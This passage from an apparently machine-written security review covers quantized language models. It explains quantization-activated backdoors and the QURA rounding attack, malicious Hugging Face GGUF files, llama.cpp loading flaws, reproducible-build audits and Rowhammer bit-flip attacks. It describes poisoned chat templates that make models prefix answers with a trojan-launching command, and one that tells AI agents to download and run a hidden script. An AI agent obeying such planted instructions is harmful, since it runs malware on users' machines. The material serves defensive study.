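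ReQOR's developers ran this comparison, and independent tests could rank the methods differently. They used the settings from the original studies for QVec and FlipGuard instead of tuning them for each model, which probably explains part of QVec's large drop in MMLU score. The three older attacks targeted only simple formats, so the main results don't cover GGUF's k-quants.

### Choosing settings without knowing the attack

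Tuning those methods properly would also have required examples of the attack. QVec tries several values of α, discards those that reduce accuracy too much, and picks the one with the lowest attack success, which can't be measured without such examples. Yet Yang and colleagues assume that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's goal. *ReQOR* identifies the same problem in FlipGuard and random noise, while QuantGuard and ReQOR itself don't require measuring attack success.

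A defender could instead choose the strongest correction that keeps benchmark scores above a chosen minimum. This needs no knowledge of the attack, but it may reduce accuracy even when the model is clean. It can also fail to provide any protection. In one of Yang and colleagues' 4-bit tests on Tiny-ImageNet, no stable setting preserved 98% of the original accuracy. In that case QVec falls back to α = 0, which is ordinary quantization, and the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time without a defense.

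The objection is weaker for adding noise to language models, since a noise level of 0.001 worked reasonably well in all 36 combinations without adjustment. But that level came from earlier experiments against a known attack, and the results on image classifiers and the outlier attack give little reason to trust it against an unfamiliar one.

### Attackers who know the defense

A supplier who knows which repair method converters use can design a backdoor to survive it. Li, Cai and colleagues tested this by training a backdoor to stay active even if every weight was rounded the opposite way. It succeeded 98.6% of the time under those conditions but only 1.7% against EFRAP, which changes the rounding selectively. The test is less demanding than it sounds because the attacker prepared for a cruder defense than EFRAP. A more determined attacker could include EFRAP's selection process in the training.

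Yang and colleagues tested QVec against an attacker who used large outlier weights to disrupt its correction. On Gemma-2B, QVec still cut mentions of McDonald's from 89.7% to 0.33%. On a 4-bit image classifier, it cut the attack's success rate from 50.1% to 20.3%, although the outliers had already reduced the classifier's accuracy from 92.7% to 53.1%.

These results now look too optimistic, because QVec made little difference against Zhan and colleagues' outlier attack. The two tests used different models and settings, so they are not directly comparable. But Zhan and colleagues designed their outliers to make an attack work on difficult formats, while Yang and colleagues added theirs to an older attack to test their own defense. A defense that works against attacks its developers devised may still fail against attacks devised by others.

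*ReQOR* does not test its defense against an attacker who has adapted to it, but acknowledges that such an attacker could try to make the damage from quantization barely visible on harmless inputs. The defense learns what to restore from 50 harmless prompts, so it could overlook a change that matters only when a secret trigger appears. The backdoors in the paper's experiments needed no trigger, so ordinary prompts could expose the changes behind them.

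## Tampering during conversion and inside the model file

Even if a model's original weights are clean, someone can tamper with it later. Whoever converts the model can plant a backdoor while rounding the weights. A publisher can leave the weights alone and add malicious instructions or a hidden program to the file. A malformed file can also exploit a bug in the software that opens it.

Only tampering with the rounding depends on low precision. Poisoned files and loading flaws are risks of the GGUF format and its software, so they affect a 16-bit GGUF model as much as a 4-bit one.

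### Backdoors planted by the converter

In a quantization-activated backdoor attack, a malicious supplier hides a backdoor that an honest converter activates by quantizing the model. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes QURA, an attack in which a malicious converter adds a backdoor to a clean model during quantization. The attacker might work for a company that quantizes customers' models, or might slip malicious code into an open-source quantization tool. The customer provides a trained model and a few calibration samples, and gets back a quantized model that seems to work normally.

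The malicious code adds a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture, to copies of the calibration samples. It then estimates how much each weight matters for the attacker's chosen answer and for ordinary accuracy. If a weight matters for the backdoor but has little effect on accuracy, the code rounds it in the direction that favors the attacker's answer. It rounds most of the other weights to preserve accuracy. The effect on each layer is small, but it builds up across layers.

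Suppose a layer multiplies two activations by the weights 0.68 and 0.52 and adds the products. If the quantized weights must be multiples of 0.2, ordinary rounding turns both into 0.6. A dishonest converter could round them to 0.8 and 0.4 instead.

| Input | Activations | Original sum | Ordinary rounding | Dishonest rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 and 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| With trigger | 2 and 0 | 1.36 | 1.20 | 1.60 |

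The ordinary input gives the same result in all three versions. If the next layer reacts only to values above 1.5, the trigger has an effect only in the dishonest version.

On VGG-16, an image classifier, the attack succeeded 100% of the time and lowered accuracy by only 0.8%. Chen and colleagues report success rates of nearly 100% in most of their experiments. An attacker can alter a model more in coarse formats, because each rounding choice moves a weight further when the steps are larger. In a preliminary test on ResNet18, a white square reduced accuracy much more at 4 bits than at 8.

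A customer can't detect the tampering just by looking for weights that weren't rounded to the nearest value, since legitimate methods such as GPTQ also produce them. Repair methods such as EFRAP don't help if the attacker controls the software that would apply them. But the original model is clean, so quantizing it again with trustworthy software removes the backdoor.

Chen and colleagues formulated the attack for classifiers, so it is unclear how well it would work on a model that writes text. As evidence that attackers can get this kind of access, they cite incidents that involved other software. In one, an intern at ByteDance allegedly planted malicious code in the company's AI training system in 2024.

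### Instructions and programs hidden in GGUF files

A GGUF file begins with metadata and a table of where each tensor is stored, followed by the weights. The metadata includes the chat template, a small program that can add instructions the user never sees in the chat window.

The security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five with malicious GGUF files, which users had downloaded 2,428 times by the next day (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). The hub had 226,310 GGUF repositories at the time (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*), so about one in 45,000 was malicious. Düzgün's tool looks for poisoned templates and hidden data, so it would not find a backdoor in the weights.

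Two of the repositories, with 1,946 of the downloads, belonged to an account called Mir2k. Each file had a Windows trojan after the last tensor. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts of the file that the table points to, so they skipped the trojan and the model worked normally. One of the two copies of the trojan was compressed, which kept antivirus software from recognizing it.

Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. Loading the model did not start the trojan, but copying and running the command extracted it from the model file and started it. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, the trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. People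 who downloaded the files before 26 November have the trojan on their computers but not the new templates.

The other three repositories, from an account called timdedid, targeted AI agents. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

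Cornelißen checked parts of this account independently. By 29 November, Hugging Face's API listed all five repositories as disabled. Ollama still offered a timdedid model, downloaded 173 times, whose file had the same hash as one of the malicious files. Düzgün counts each download as a victim in the report's title, but one person can download a file several times and never run the command. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

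Cornelißen reports that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. One of the Mir2k models had 9 billion weights, which take up about 5 GB even at 4.5 bits each. Both accounts advertised "uncensored" models, which usually come from third parties rather than the original makers. Mir2k had also created twelve empty repositories named after models that people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B.

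Models in formats other than GGUF also have chat templates, which attackers can poison too. Hiding a program after the weights is easier in GGUF than in Safetensors, whose loader rejects files with unexplained extra data. In 2021, the EvilModel study hid malware in the lowest bits of a model's weights. Rounding those weights to 4 bits during quantization would normally destroy the malware.

### Flaws in the software that opens the file

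The Mir2k trojan needed the user's help. A flaw in the loading software can be more dangerous, because opening a malicious file may be enough to trigger it.

Several of the flaws in llama.cpp involve *integer overflow*. The program calculates how much memory a tensor needs by multiplying the dimensions given in the file. A 64-bit whole number can't exceed 2^64 − 1, and larger results start again from zero. If a malicious file's dimensions imply a size of 2^64 + 4,000,000 bytes, the program reserves only 4 MB. It may then write past the end of that space into memory used for other purposes. An attacker who controls what it writes there may be able to run code on the computer.

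INCIBE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw like this one and rates its severity at 7.8 out of 10. The llama.cpp developers fixed it in build b7824. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-33298* reports that the flaw affected none of the software company's supported products.

*CVE-2026-27940* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a bug in the llama.cpp function that opens GGUF files. An overflow made the program reserve too little memory, and it then wrote at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of that memory. The developers had already fixed a similar bug in the same function, *CVE-2025-53630*, but had missed some cases, which they fixed in build b8146.

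INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65315* (2026) describes how a GGUF file smaller than 1 KB could crash an Ollama server. The file listed an enormous data size, and Ollama tried to reserve that much memory without first checking it against the file's actual size. Underhill's *DEF CON 34* (2026) reports that researchers presented ten llama.cpp vulnerabilities at a security conference in August.

Some of the year's most severe llama.cpp flaws were in an optional component that divides a model among several machines, and did not involve model files. An attacker could reach them over the network without a password. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) rates the severity of one at 9.8. Another became public in November, but Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, found no reports of attacks using it. The developers had already warned users not to run this component on an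 open network.

The advisories on malicious files likewise describe possible attacks, not actual ones. Updating llama.cpp fixes the known flaws, but people who use it through another program depend on that program's developers to include the update.

### Why signatures are not enough

Users also need a way to check that a quantized file is what its publisher claims. The usual proposal is better *provenance*, a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it was made.

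Digital signatures provide part of that record. The publisher computes the file's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file does, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then check that the file is unaltered and came from the holder of that key. Liu and Tsai note that NVIDIA already signs the models it publishes in its NGC catalog.

A signature on the original weights does not cover a quantized file, because quantization changes the contents and therefore the hash. One original can also have many legitimate conversions, so users cannot rely on its signature to decide which quantized files to accept.

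The converter can sign the quantized file, but the signature proves only who published it. A converter who had planted a backdoor with QURA could also sign the result. The converter is usually not the model's maker, so the two parties' signatures do not connect the original to the quantized version.

To establish that connection, someone has to repeat the conversion from the signed weights and compare the hashes. If they match, the result is a *bit-exact rebuild*, and the conversion was faithful to its stated inputs. This already works for much ordinary software, including more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux distribution.

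### An audit of popular models

Liu and Tsai examined whether outsiders could rebuild popular GGUF files in the same way. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluded two that contained no GGUF weight file, and checked one file from each of the remaining 198.

A reliable rebuild needs the full-precision weights, the version of the quantization software, the importance matrix if the converter used one, and the *build environment*, which includes the processor type and the settings used to compile the software. None of the 198 repositories recorded all of this information.

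| What the repository disclosed | Repositories out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Full-precision weights (its own or the declared base model's) and any importance matrix | 148 |
| The same, counting only weights in the repository itself | 111 |
| llama.cpp release, on the model card | 19 |
| Complete build environment | 0 |
| Everything needed for a rebuild | 0 |

Some of these files can still be rebuilt. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so every file's metadata automatically failed that check. Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards, but found only one with even some of the compiler settings. For 44 of the files, they did not establish that the environment affects the result. A verifier can also try several likely environments to see whether one produces a match. That worked for at least three of the 198 files, but Liu and Tsai did not try it on most of the others.

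### Two missing details

They then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, all by bartowski, a publisher that discloses more than most. Each repository included the full-precision weights and the importance matrix, and named the llama.cpp release. Even so, following the model card reproduced only one of the eight files.

One missing detail was the recipe, the publisher's undisclosed choice of format for each tensor. In the Q4_K_M files of the Qwen3.5 models, the recipe differed from llama.cpp's standard choice for 75 to 100 tensors. A verifier can copy the formats from the file's header. Quantizing the smallest Qwen3.5 model with only the format name reproduced none of its 23 published versions, but adding the recipe reproduced all 23.

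The other missing detail was a compiler setting for *floating-point contraction*. Many calculations multiply two numbers and add a third. Some processors can do both in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.45 − 1.78. The exact product is 1.7835. Rounding it to 1.78 before subtracting gives 0, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0035.

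Such small differences can matter when llama.cpp searches for the best scale for a block of weights. If two scales are almost equally good, it may pick different ones on different computers, and some of the weights then get different codes.

The table shows how many tensors matched exactly. The ARM computer was an Apple M4, whose compiler combines the two operations by default. For the Qwen3.5 models, the standard build for the x86 computer rounded each operation separately.

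| File | Tensors in file | ARM, model card only | ARM, with recipe | ARM, with recipe and contraction off | x86, with recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 140 | 193 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 140 | 193 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 184 | 252 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 298 | 334 | 334 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 298 | 334 | 334 | 335 |
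| Qwen3.5 4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 141 | 141 | 141 | 170 |

With both details, seven of the eight files matched on the x86 computer and five on the ARM computer. Two of the three ARM mismatches were harmless. In each, one tensor contained blocks of zeros that the two processors stored as different bytes with the same numerical value.

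Liu and Tsai tried six environments but never reproduced the published Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5 7B. The publisher had made it with an older llama.cpp release that adapts its code to the processor it is built on, and none of the six environments matched the publisher's. Rebuilding an old file also means running old software, which may have the loading flaws described above, so it is safer to do this on an isolated machine.

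#### Making different computers agree

In a separate experiment with a newer release, Liu and Tsai quantized one model to four formats on both computers. With the default settings, only the Q8_0 files were identical. When they compiled the software with contraction turned off (`-ffp-contract=off`), the files matched in all four formats. Another developer had already proposed this setting for llama.cpp to fix this problem.

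Turning contraction off had no measurable effect on quality. The Q4_K_M model's perplexity was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. llama.cpp had not adopted the proposal as of September 2026.

The importance matrix is harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same model and sample text, but none of its 186 entries matched the published values exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.006%, yet quantizing with the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore have to supply the matrix, not just the sample text.

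These results cover quantization on CPUs with llama.cpp. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ often run on GPUs, where exact rebuilds may be harder. Liu and Tsai suggest these cases may need special hardware that certifies which program ran on which inputs.

### Why an almost identical file is not enough

A verifier who can't reproduce a file exactly could accept one that is nearly the same. Differences that don't come from tampering are usually small. Changing the contraction setting altered 0.22% of the weights in a Q4_K_M model, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a 4-bit code by one step moves a weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as far.

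But some honest environments differ more than others, so a verifier who doesn't know which one the converter used has to tolerate larger differences. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could hide about 2 million one-step changes within that tolerance.

An attack can work with far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai altered a single row of the model's embedding table, keeping each change below their test's threshold for suspicious changes. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The same method changed the answer to a second prompt but failed on a third, "two plus two equals".

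Checking a random sample of the file is also a poor substitute for a full rebuild. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block, a verifier has to check about:

blocks to check ≈ 3 × total blocks / altered blocks

A 7-billion-weight model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker altered 100 of them, a verifier checking blocks at random would have to rebuild about 810,000 to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If the attacker altered only one, the verifier would have to rebuild 95% of the model for the same chance. The verifier may also need to download all the original weights to check their signature, so sampling saves little.

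Liu and Tsai therefore propose that converters sign a list of everything that went into the file: the hashes of the original weights and importance matrix, the recipe, the build environment, and other contents such as the chat template. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish their results in a public log that nobody can secretly edit. Users could check the log instead of rebuilding the model.

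### What an exact rebuild cannot expose

A rebuild proves that the conversion was faithful, but not that the original model was safe. If the supplier has planted a quantization-activated backdoor in the original weights, every honest rebuilder will produce the same backdoored file and report a match. This follows from the method itself, not from an experiment. Liu and Tsai briefly tried the GGUF attack by Egashira and colleagues on a 0.5-billion-weight model, but could not produce a working backdoor.

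The same limit applies to the other inputs. A hash shows which importance matrix the converter used, but not whether someone designed it to cause harm. A match also doesn't show that the model works, since the broken Ollama files that Patodiya rebuilt were exact conversions.

A rebuild that covers only the weights can also miss poisoned templates and hidden programs. Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors in their trial, partly because llama.cpp records in the metadata where the importance matrix was stored on the converter's computer. A file with Mir2k's template and trojan could have passed that comparison. Checking the whole file against the converter's signed list would reveal later changes, but a malicious publisher could put a poisoned template on the list from the start.

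Exact rebuilding also conflicts with some backdoor defenses. EFRAP and QuantGuard deliberately round some weights differently from the standard software, so their output would not match a standard conversion. Anyone who converts a model with them would have to publish the method, settings and any sample data so that others could repeat both the repair and the quantization.

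## Memory faults and information leaks on the chip

Even a faithfully converted model can run with the wrong weights. When a program loads a model, it copies the weights into memory, where other software on the same machine may be able to change them. A *bit-flip attack* changes a model's behavior by altering individual bits of its weights in memory. Other attacks read the weights or the network's design from the chip without changing anything.

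### What one flipped bit does

The damage from a flipped bit depends on the number format. With a scale of 0.01, INT8 stores the weight 0.05 as the integer 5, or 00000101 in binary. The top bit of a signed 8-bit integer counts as −128, so flipping it changes the stored integer to 5 − 128 = −123 and the weight to −1.23.

In FP16, flipping the top exponent bit of the same weight adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. FP32 and BF16 have three more exponent bits, so the factor is 2^128.

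| Format of the weight 0.05 | Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|---|
| INT8, scale 0.01 | Top bit of the code | −1.23 |
| FP16 | Top exponent bit | About 3,277 |
| FP32 or BF16 | Top exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10^37 |
| INT8, with the scale in FP16 | Top exponent bit of the scale | About 3,277 |

Flipping one bit of an INT8 code changes the weight by at most 128 steps, about the size of the largest weight the codes can represent. A flip in a floating-point weight can change it far more. Nearly all trained weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it makes them enormous.

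The last row of the table shows that block formats are vulnerable through their shared scales. Q8_0, GGUF's 8-bit format, stores one FP16 scale with every 32 codes. If a bit flip turns a scale of 0.01 into 655, the code 5 stands for about 3,277, and the other 31 weights in the block grow by the same factor. One bit in 272 can cause such a large change, compared with one in 16 in an FP16 model.

MXFP4's 8-bit scale is just an exponent, so flipping its top bit changes all 32 weights in the block by a factor of 2^128. For an NVFP4 block scale, the factor is only 256. But NVFP4 also has a 32-bit scale for the whole tensor, and flipping a bit of that scale changes every weight in the tensor.

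### How Rowhammer flips bits

Most of these attacks rely on *Rowhammer*. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in closely packed rows. Reading one row many times rapidly makes charge leak from cells in neighboring rows. The memory restores every cell's charge at regular intervals, but if a cell loses too much charge before then, its bit flips. An attacker can therefore change another program's data without access to it.

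Only some cells are weak enough to flip, and their positions differ between chips. Many memory chips also track heavily used rows and refresh neighboring rows early, but attackers have repeatedly found ways around this protection.

### Attacks on chosen weights

Early research on image classifiers made quantization look like a defense against bit flips. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) simulated these faults in 32-bit networks and found that a single flip could reduce accuracy by up to 99%, and that almost half the weights were vulnerable. According to *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026), one of these networks had no vulnerable weights after 8-bit quantization.

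Attackers then began to search for damaging combinations of bits. In 2019, Rakin, He and Fan introduced a search that uses gradients to find the bit whose flip would increase the network's error most, flips it and repeats. The search needed an average of 28 flips to ruin a quantized ResNet-20 and 541 to ruin a version with one-bit weights. The attacker needs the exact weights and some test data, and each chosen bit must be stored in a weak memory cell.

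In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a discrete graphics card. They tested parts of the memory on three NVIDIA GPUs and found eight bit flips on the RTX A6000, a workstation card, but none on the A100 or a laptop RTX 3080.

They then used four of the flips against five image classifiers in FP16. Two hit the top exponent bit of a weight and cut accuracy from 57–80% to almost zero. The other two hit fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. These figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, though eight attempts were enough on average for one of the damaging flips.

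The experiment did not include quantized models. Each of the two damaging flips would have changed an INT8 weight by 64 steps if it had hit the same position in the byte, which is a change of 0.64 at a scale of 0.01.

A single bit flip can also plant a backdoor. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues) describes OneFlip, a 2025 attack on 32-bit image classifiers. The attacker picks a weight in the last layer that one flip would raise moderately, for example from 0.75 to 1.5, then designs a trigger that raises the activation feeding this weight, say from 0.1 to 10. After the flip, an ordinary image adds 0.15 to the score of the attacker's chosen class, which makes little difference, but an image with the trigger adds 15. The attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on average and lowered accuracy by 0.06%.

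Earlier backdoor attacks on quantized networks needed roughly 10 to 100 bit flips. That comparison favors quantization, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number format, because in most of the earlier attacks the attacker chose the trigger first and then looked for bits to match it. One flip can also more than double an INT8 weight, for example from 0.50 to 1.14 with a scale of 0.01.

### The parts that stay in high precision

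Quantized models usually keep some small tensors in high precision. Image classifiers often store their *biases*, constants that each layer adds to its sums, as 32-bit integers. Language models typically keep the weights of their normalization layers, which rescale the activations, in floating point.

A bit flip in a 32-bit bias can do far more damage than one in an 8-bit weight. The bias uses the same scale as the running total, which is the weight scale times the activation scale. If both of those scales are 0.01, one step of the bias is 0.0001, and flipping its top bit moves it by 2^31 steps, or about 215,000.

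Abumandour and colleagues built an attack, CoarseHammer, that exploits this weakness. They first flipped single random bits in an 8-bit ResNet18. Flipping a bit in a quantized tensor typically had no effect on accuracy, while flipping one in a high-precision tensor typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points.

Quantized tensors contain over 99.96% of the bits in the four language models tested, so random faults rarely hit anything else. Even 64 random bit flips reduced these models to guessing in at most 12.5% of runs. The shared scales may account for some of those failures, since 64 random flips have about a one-in-five chance of hitting the top exponent bit of at least one Q8_0 scale.

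Up to 64 bit flips, placed only in the high-precision tensors, reduced the language models to guessing in at least 81.5% of runs. Six image classifiers failed in at least 89.8% of runs with up to 32 flips. Using fewer bits for the weights did not prevent these failures. Llama 3.2 3B failed in 96% of runs in both Q6_K and Q4_K_M because those formats leave the normalization weights unchanged.

The attacker has to know the network's structure but not its weights. The attack works with any bit in the chosen tensors, which makes weak memory cells much easier to exploit. Abumandour and colleagues calculate that if one cell in 100 million can flip and the attacker has examined 1 GiB of memory, the chance of being able to flip one particular bit is about 0.26%. The chance of being able to flip at least one bit in the high-precision tensors is 94.8% or higher for each of the six classifiers.

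They also ran the complete attack on an older Intel server with ordinary DDR4 memory and built-in Rowhammer protection. All four language models typically fell to 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. ResNet50 fell from 96.1% to 13.4%, and the other classifiers fell to about the level of guessing.

An operator would probably notice this attack, because it sabotages the model rather than planting a hidden backdoor. Reloading the model restores the weights, but the attacker can repeat the attack. The attacker's program also has to run on the same machine as the model. Many proposed defenses would not help, because they check only the quantized weights. Limiting each layer's activations to their normal range made no difference for the classifiers, because INT8 inference already clips activations to nearly the same range.

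Software could protect the vulnerable tensors directly by keeping two extra copies of them and comparing all three to find and repair a bit flip. The extra copies would make a language model less than 0.1% larger. The block scales would need separate protection.

### Attacks that bypass the weights

An attacker can also use Rowhammer to change *page tables*, the records of which memory each program can use. GPUs store these tables in the same memory as models. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the page tables of an A6000, which gave an ordinary program access to all of the GPU's memory.

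The program could then copy a language model's weights and other users' encryption keys. The researchers also reduced the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to zero by changing one instruction in NVIDIA's matrix library, without altering the models' weights. They also took control of the host computer. Quantization doesn't protect against this attack, because the attack doesn't depend on the model's number format.

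Two other teams also independently took over host computers through bit flips in GPU memory, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Their attacks worked only with the *IOMMU* off. This hardware limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach, and it is off by default on many computers. GPUBreach worked with the IOMMU on, because it corrupted data that the GPU's driver trusted and was allowed to share.

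### Error correction

*Error-correcting code* (ECC) memory stores extra bits that let it detect and repair faults. On the A6000, each 16 bytes of data appear to have one byte of ECC, which can correct one flipped bit and detect two. ECC would have stopped GPUHammer and GPUBreach.

In July 2025, NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC). The company also said the risk of Rowhammer bit flips varies with the "DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings" (The Hacker News, 2025). Hopper and Blackwell cards that have ECC inside their memory chips use it automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

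ECC takes up about 3 GB of the A6000's 48 GB of memory, or about 6.5%, and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. People who quantize a model to fit it onto a card therefore have a reason to leave ECC off. GPUBreach found that two cloud providers rented out such cards with ECC off by default.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then showed in *GPUThor* that ECC was not enough. Their more intense attack produced about 114,000 flips per GB on an A6000 with ECC off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With ECC on, it caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, about one an hour. Each one stopped every program on the GPU until it was reset. In one further case, three bits flipped together, and the card treated them as a single-bit error and changed the wrong bit.

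Both kinds of error allowed the researchers to take over the host. After an uncorrectable error, programs on the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough for the attack to finish if the IOMMU was off. The undetected triple flip worked even with the IOMMU on, but the researchers found only one, compared with 26 usable uncorrectable errors.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports the takeover on four card models with error correction (ECC) enabled. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this only on the A6000, because the cloud provider did not let them enable ECC on the other three. They found no bit flips on cards with high-bandwidth memory or on the newer graphics cards they tested.

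NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a US consortium that shares computing power for research, the company now recommends combining ECC with the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and reviewing how users share GPUs. It says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. The GPUThor results better support the claim that it limits a takeover than the claim that it blocks one.

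Monitoring is also limited because the A6000's counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction and memory that counts how often each row is read, both of which would require new hardware.

### Isolation between users

Giving each customer a whole GPU prevents customers from flipping bits in each other's models through shared GPU memory. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, available on some data-center cards, divides a GPU's memory between customers so that they don't share rows. Neither arrangement protects the host from a malicious program that a customer runs on the GPU.

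Researchers have proposed keeping different programs' data physically apart in ordinary computer memory. Abumandour and colleagues cite two such systems that would stop CoarseHammer. One uses 7.2% more memory on average, and the other can use up to 50% more.

### Proving that a flip is harmless

Formal verification can prove that certain bit flips will not change a network's answer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, replace a weight that an attacker might alter with the range of values it could take after a flip. A 4-bit code of −1, for example, could become 7, −5, −3 or −2, so the range runs from −5 to 7. Their method calculates bounds on the network's outputs for every input in a chosen region.

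If the right answer keeps the highest score throughout, no flip of that weight can change the answer for those inputs. If the bounds are too wide to tell, the method turns the question into an exact optimization problem, which takes longer to solve.

The method handled one to four flipped bits in networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and 4-bit to 8-bit weights. The networks read handwritten digits or advised aircraft on avoiding collisions, and the method proved most of the ordinary networks safe from the flips considered. This is useful for a small controller in a vehicle or an aircraft. A language model with 8 billion weights at 4.5 bits each is much larger, with 36 billion bits, and CoarseHammer flipped about 130 bits at a time in the models it attacked.

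Zhang and colleagues also assume that biases have as few bits as the weights. Their proofs therefore do not cover networks with 32-bit biases, which are CoarseHammer's main target in image classifiers.

### Leaks and faults on FPGAs and edge chips

Attackers can also cause faults without Rowhammer. When two customers share an FPGA, one can cause faults in the other's circuit by disturbing their shared power supply. With physical access, an attacker can flip bits in on-chip memory with a laser. Abumandour and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gongye and Fei injected single bit flips into quantized networks on an FPGA. The scales of the quantized layers were single points of failure, which agrees with the arithmetic for block formats.

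A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions also depend on the numbers it processes, so measuring them can reveal a private model. In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina and colleagues recovered the structure and weights of small networks from the emissions of two microcontrollers. In *TPUXtract* (2024), Kurian and colleagues measured Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for 8-bit networks, and recovered settings such as the type and size of each layer with 99.91% accuracy, but not the weights.

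Knowing a model's structure is enough for CoarseHammer, and an attacker may not need a probe to learn it. Other programs on the same machine can infer the structure from timing, and anyone can look it up if the model is public. Rowhammer can also leak data, because whether a cell flips depends partly on the bits stored around it. One earlier attack used this effect to recover up to 90% of a network's weight bits.

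Low precision should make weights easier to extract because each weight has fewer possible values. An attacker who measures power typically guesses a weight's value, predicts the signal it would produce for known inputs and keeps the guess that fits best. An FP16 weight has 65,536 possible values, an INT8 weight 256 and a 4-bit weight 16. The attacker's work does not shrink in proportion, because attackers can recover a long number in parts. Chips built for low precision also do many multiplications at once, which makes each one harder to pick out in the power signal. A direct test would compare extraction from the same network on the same chip at two precisions.

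Quantization also reduces how much data an attacker with access to GPU memory must copy to steal a model. A 4.5-bit model is less than a third the size of the 16-bit original. This matters only for private models, since anyone can download a public one.

### How quantization changes each risk

| Risk | Effect of quantization | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random memory faults | Lowers it | The model occupies fewer cells, and most flips change a weight only slightly |
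| Flips in chosen weights | Probably lowers it | Each flip does less damage, but comparisons between attacks also involve different methods |
| Flips in biases and normalization weights | Little protection | These tensors usually stay in high precision |
| Flips in shared scales | Adds a weak point | One flip can alter a whole block or tensor |
| Flips in page tables or program code | None | The attack doesn't depend on the model's number format |
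| Extraction of private weights | Probably raises it | Each weight has fewer possible values, and the whole model is smaller to copy |

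## Has security been overlooked?

The claim that people who deploy quantized models have overlooked security depends on four premises:

1. Deployers choose formats for memory, speed and accuracy.
2. Security tests often cover a different version of the model from the one that runs.
3. The difference between the two versions can matter for security.
4. No common rule or practice closes the gap.

Experiments have established the third claim. The evidence for the others is weaker because it comes mostly from published advice and researchers' assumptions, not from observing what deployers do. Even if all four are true, deployers may not have been careless, since some may know about the risk and have good reasons to worry more about other risks.

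### How deployers choose a format

Published advice on choosing a format is mostly about performance. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) bases its recommendations for each kind of hardware on its own measurements. For a server with at least 16 GB of GPU memory, it recommends INT8, which cut memory use by 40% to 45% and reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%. For a phone with 4 to 6 GB, it recommends 4-bit integers, which reduced accuracy by 1% to 2.6%. It advises against only those configurations whose accuracy collapsed.

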